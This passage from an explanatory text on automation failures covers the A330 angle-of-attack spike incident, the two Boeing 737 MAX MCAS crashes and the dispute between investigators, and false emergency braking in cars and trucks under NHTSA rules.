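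The other two units worked normally throughout, so the computers had enough information to reject the false values. The computers compared the three readings, and if one differed too much, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. ATSB found that this method was generally very effective but could not handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. The computers could accept a second spike as a true reading if it arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended.

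Such a coincidence can quickly become likely if the fault keeps repeating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a faulty unit sends ten spikes a minute at random times, each lasting 0.1 seconds. The chance that a spike is present exactly 1.2 seconds after an earlier one began is about 1.7 per cent. After 40 spikes, or four minutes, the chance that this has happened at least once is about 50 per cent. A designer who considered only one or two spikes would see little danger.

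This is one of the few cases in which investigators could report how often the fault had occurred. ATSB knew of only three occasions on which this type of unit had failed in this way, in more than 128 million hours of operation. Only one of them led to a pitch-down command, in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Because the fault was so rare, well over a decade of ordinary service had not revealed the weakness. Airbus redesigned the algorithm after the accident.

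### Response to nothing: the Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months after an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the larger engines of the MAX changed how the controls felt as the aircraft approached a stall. It worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up. If the measured angle of attack was high, MCAS turned the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, by up to 2.5° to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS started again about five seconds after they released it.

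In its report on the first crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time (HeraldNet, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*).

That aircraft, operated by Lion Air, had received a replacement left sensor the day before. The new sensor read about 21° too high. The installation test should have revealed the error, but the engineer had not recorded the measured values, and his photographs of a successful test showed a different aircraft. On the first flight with the new sensor, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely and reported some of the faults, but not that they had cut the power or that a stall warning had persisted throughout the flight.

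Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning, 29 October 2018. After the flaps were retracted for the second time, the captain kept the aircraft under control for more than five minutes by adjusting the stabiliser with the trim switch. MCAS activated about 20 times, and his inputs usually brought the stabiliser back to between 4.5 and 6.3 on its scale, where a lower setting pushes the nose further down. He then handed control to the first officer, who used the switch for shorter periods. The stabiliser went from 5.4 to 0.3 in less than a minute, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

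On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft failed shortly after take-off. Its reading rose to 74.5°, while the right sensor never exceeded 15.3°, according to EAIB's *Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ Operated by Ethiopian Airlines* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau. MCAS activated four times:

- The first activation lasted nine seconds and moved the stabiliser to 2.1. The captain had to pull on the control column with a force of more than 400 N (90 pounds).
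- The second began five seconds after the captain had finished trimming, and the ground-proximity warning sounded soon after it.
- The third did not move the stabiliser, which fits with the crew having cut its electric power.
- The fourth, almost three minutes after the third, moved the stabiliser from 2.3 to 1.0 in about five seconds.

Towards the end of the fourth activation, the nose dropped from 0.5° above the horizon to 7.8° below it in 3.5 seconds. The aircraft hit the ground within half a minute, killing all 157 people on board.

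Every nose-down command was correct under MCAS's rule, given a reading of 74.5°. A log of the system's inputs and outputs would have shown no violation, as with the robot on the rail whose estimate was 0.4 m short. The false reading also distorted the airspeed and altitude on the captain's display and set off several alarms at once, including the stall warning. None of the alarms pointed directly to the stabiliser. An alert existed for disagreement between the two sensors, but it did not work on the Lion Air aircraft.

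Boeing's safety analysis had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", the second-lowest of four levels. Only the two higher levels required a systematic analysis of which single faults could cause the failure. Several assumptions supported that rating:

- **Size of the movement.** Simulator tests of unwanted activation covered movements of up to 0.6°, the limit at high speed, but not the 2.5° that MCAS could command at low speed.
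- **Repetition.** Boeing considered repeated activations no worse than a single one, because it expected the pilots to undo each one completely.
- **Reaction time.** Following guidance from the US aviation regulator, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds.

MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.8° in three seconds. When it first activated, the Lion Air captain pulled back on the control column in less than two seconds but began to trim only after about ten seconds. The second time, he began to trim after eight seconds. By then the stabiliser had moved by more than 2°. The investigators considered this delay understandable, because pilots counter the growing force on the column by pulling before they think of trimming. The aircraft manual and the pilots' training did not mention MCAS.

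Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's investigation bureau gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS caused by the false sensor values, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the NTSB, which took part in the investigation, wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of the electric trim and their handling of the engine thrust. It argued that they could have recovered by following existing procedures. BEA (2023), the French investigation authority, agreed with Ethiopia's analysis of MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, particularly before MCAS first activated.

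All three agree that MCAS acted on a false angle of attack, but they disagree about what pilots could reasonably have done about it. One Lion Air crew landed safely with a 21° error, so recovery was possible, but a single flight can't establish how many crews would have managed it. The two crashes show that Boeing should not have relied on pilots to correct the error within three seconds every time.

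Boeing's redesign, which the US regulator approved in November 2020, compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and keeps MCAS off if their readings differ by 5.5° or more. It also limits MCAS to one activation each time the angle of attack becomes high, and keeps that activation small enough for pilots to overcome by pulling on the column. The system doesn't have to identify the faulty sensor, because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. A robot's collision filter can't switch off in the same way, because that would leave the robot without collision protection.

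### False emergency braking on the road

Developers of emergency braking for ordinary cars and trucks face the same choice as Uber. If the system brakes too readily, it may brake unnecessarily in fast traffic and cause a rear-end collision, but if it waits for certainty, it may brake too late.

NHTSA's analysis of false braking in Daimler trucks covers 347 reports and 24 crashes. In 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles over false emergency braking. That year, NHTSA closed its inquiry into unexpected braking in Tesla cars, which it had opened in 2022 after receiving 354 complaints in nine months.

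These figures show that false braking happens outside the laboratory and can cause crashes, but not how often it happens. Many drivers who experience a false activation never report it, and some report a correct one as false because they did not notice the hazard. Recall figures include every vehicle that might have the fault, whether or not it has braked falsely. The reports also leave out collisions that the brakes prevented.

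The number of reports also depends on the total distance a model's fleet drives. If two models each receive 300 reports in a year, but one fleet drove 1 billion km and the other 20 billion km, the first has 20 times as many reports per kilometre. Even comparing reports per kilometre would be unreliable if one manufacturer's customers were more likely to complain, for example after news coverage.

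The US rule on automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA adopted in 2024, includes two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers trenches in the road. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. Both tests allow mild false braking, but the system must not add more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration to any braking by the driver.

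Both tests address known causes of false alarms, since a metal plate reflects radar strongly and parked cars lie close to the vehicle's path. A system can pass them and still brake for a shadow, an overhead sign or a lorry in the next lane. By the same statistics used for missed approaches, confirming fewer than one false activation per 100,000 km would take about 300,000 km on ordinary roads with no false activations. The manufacturer would have to repeat much of that driving after any software change that could affect the braking decision.
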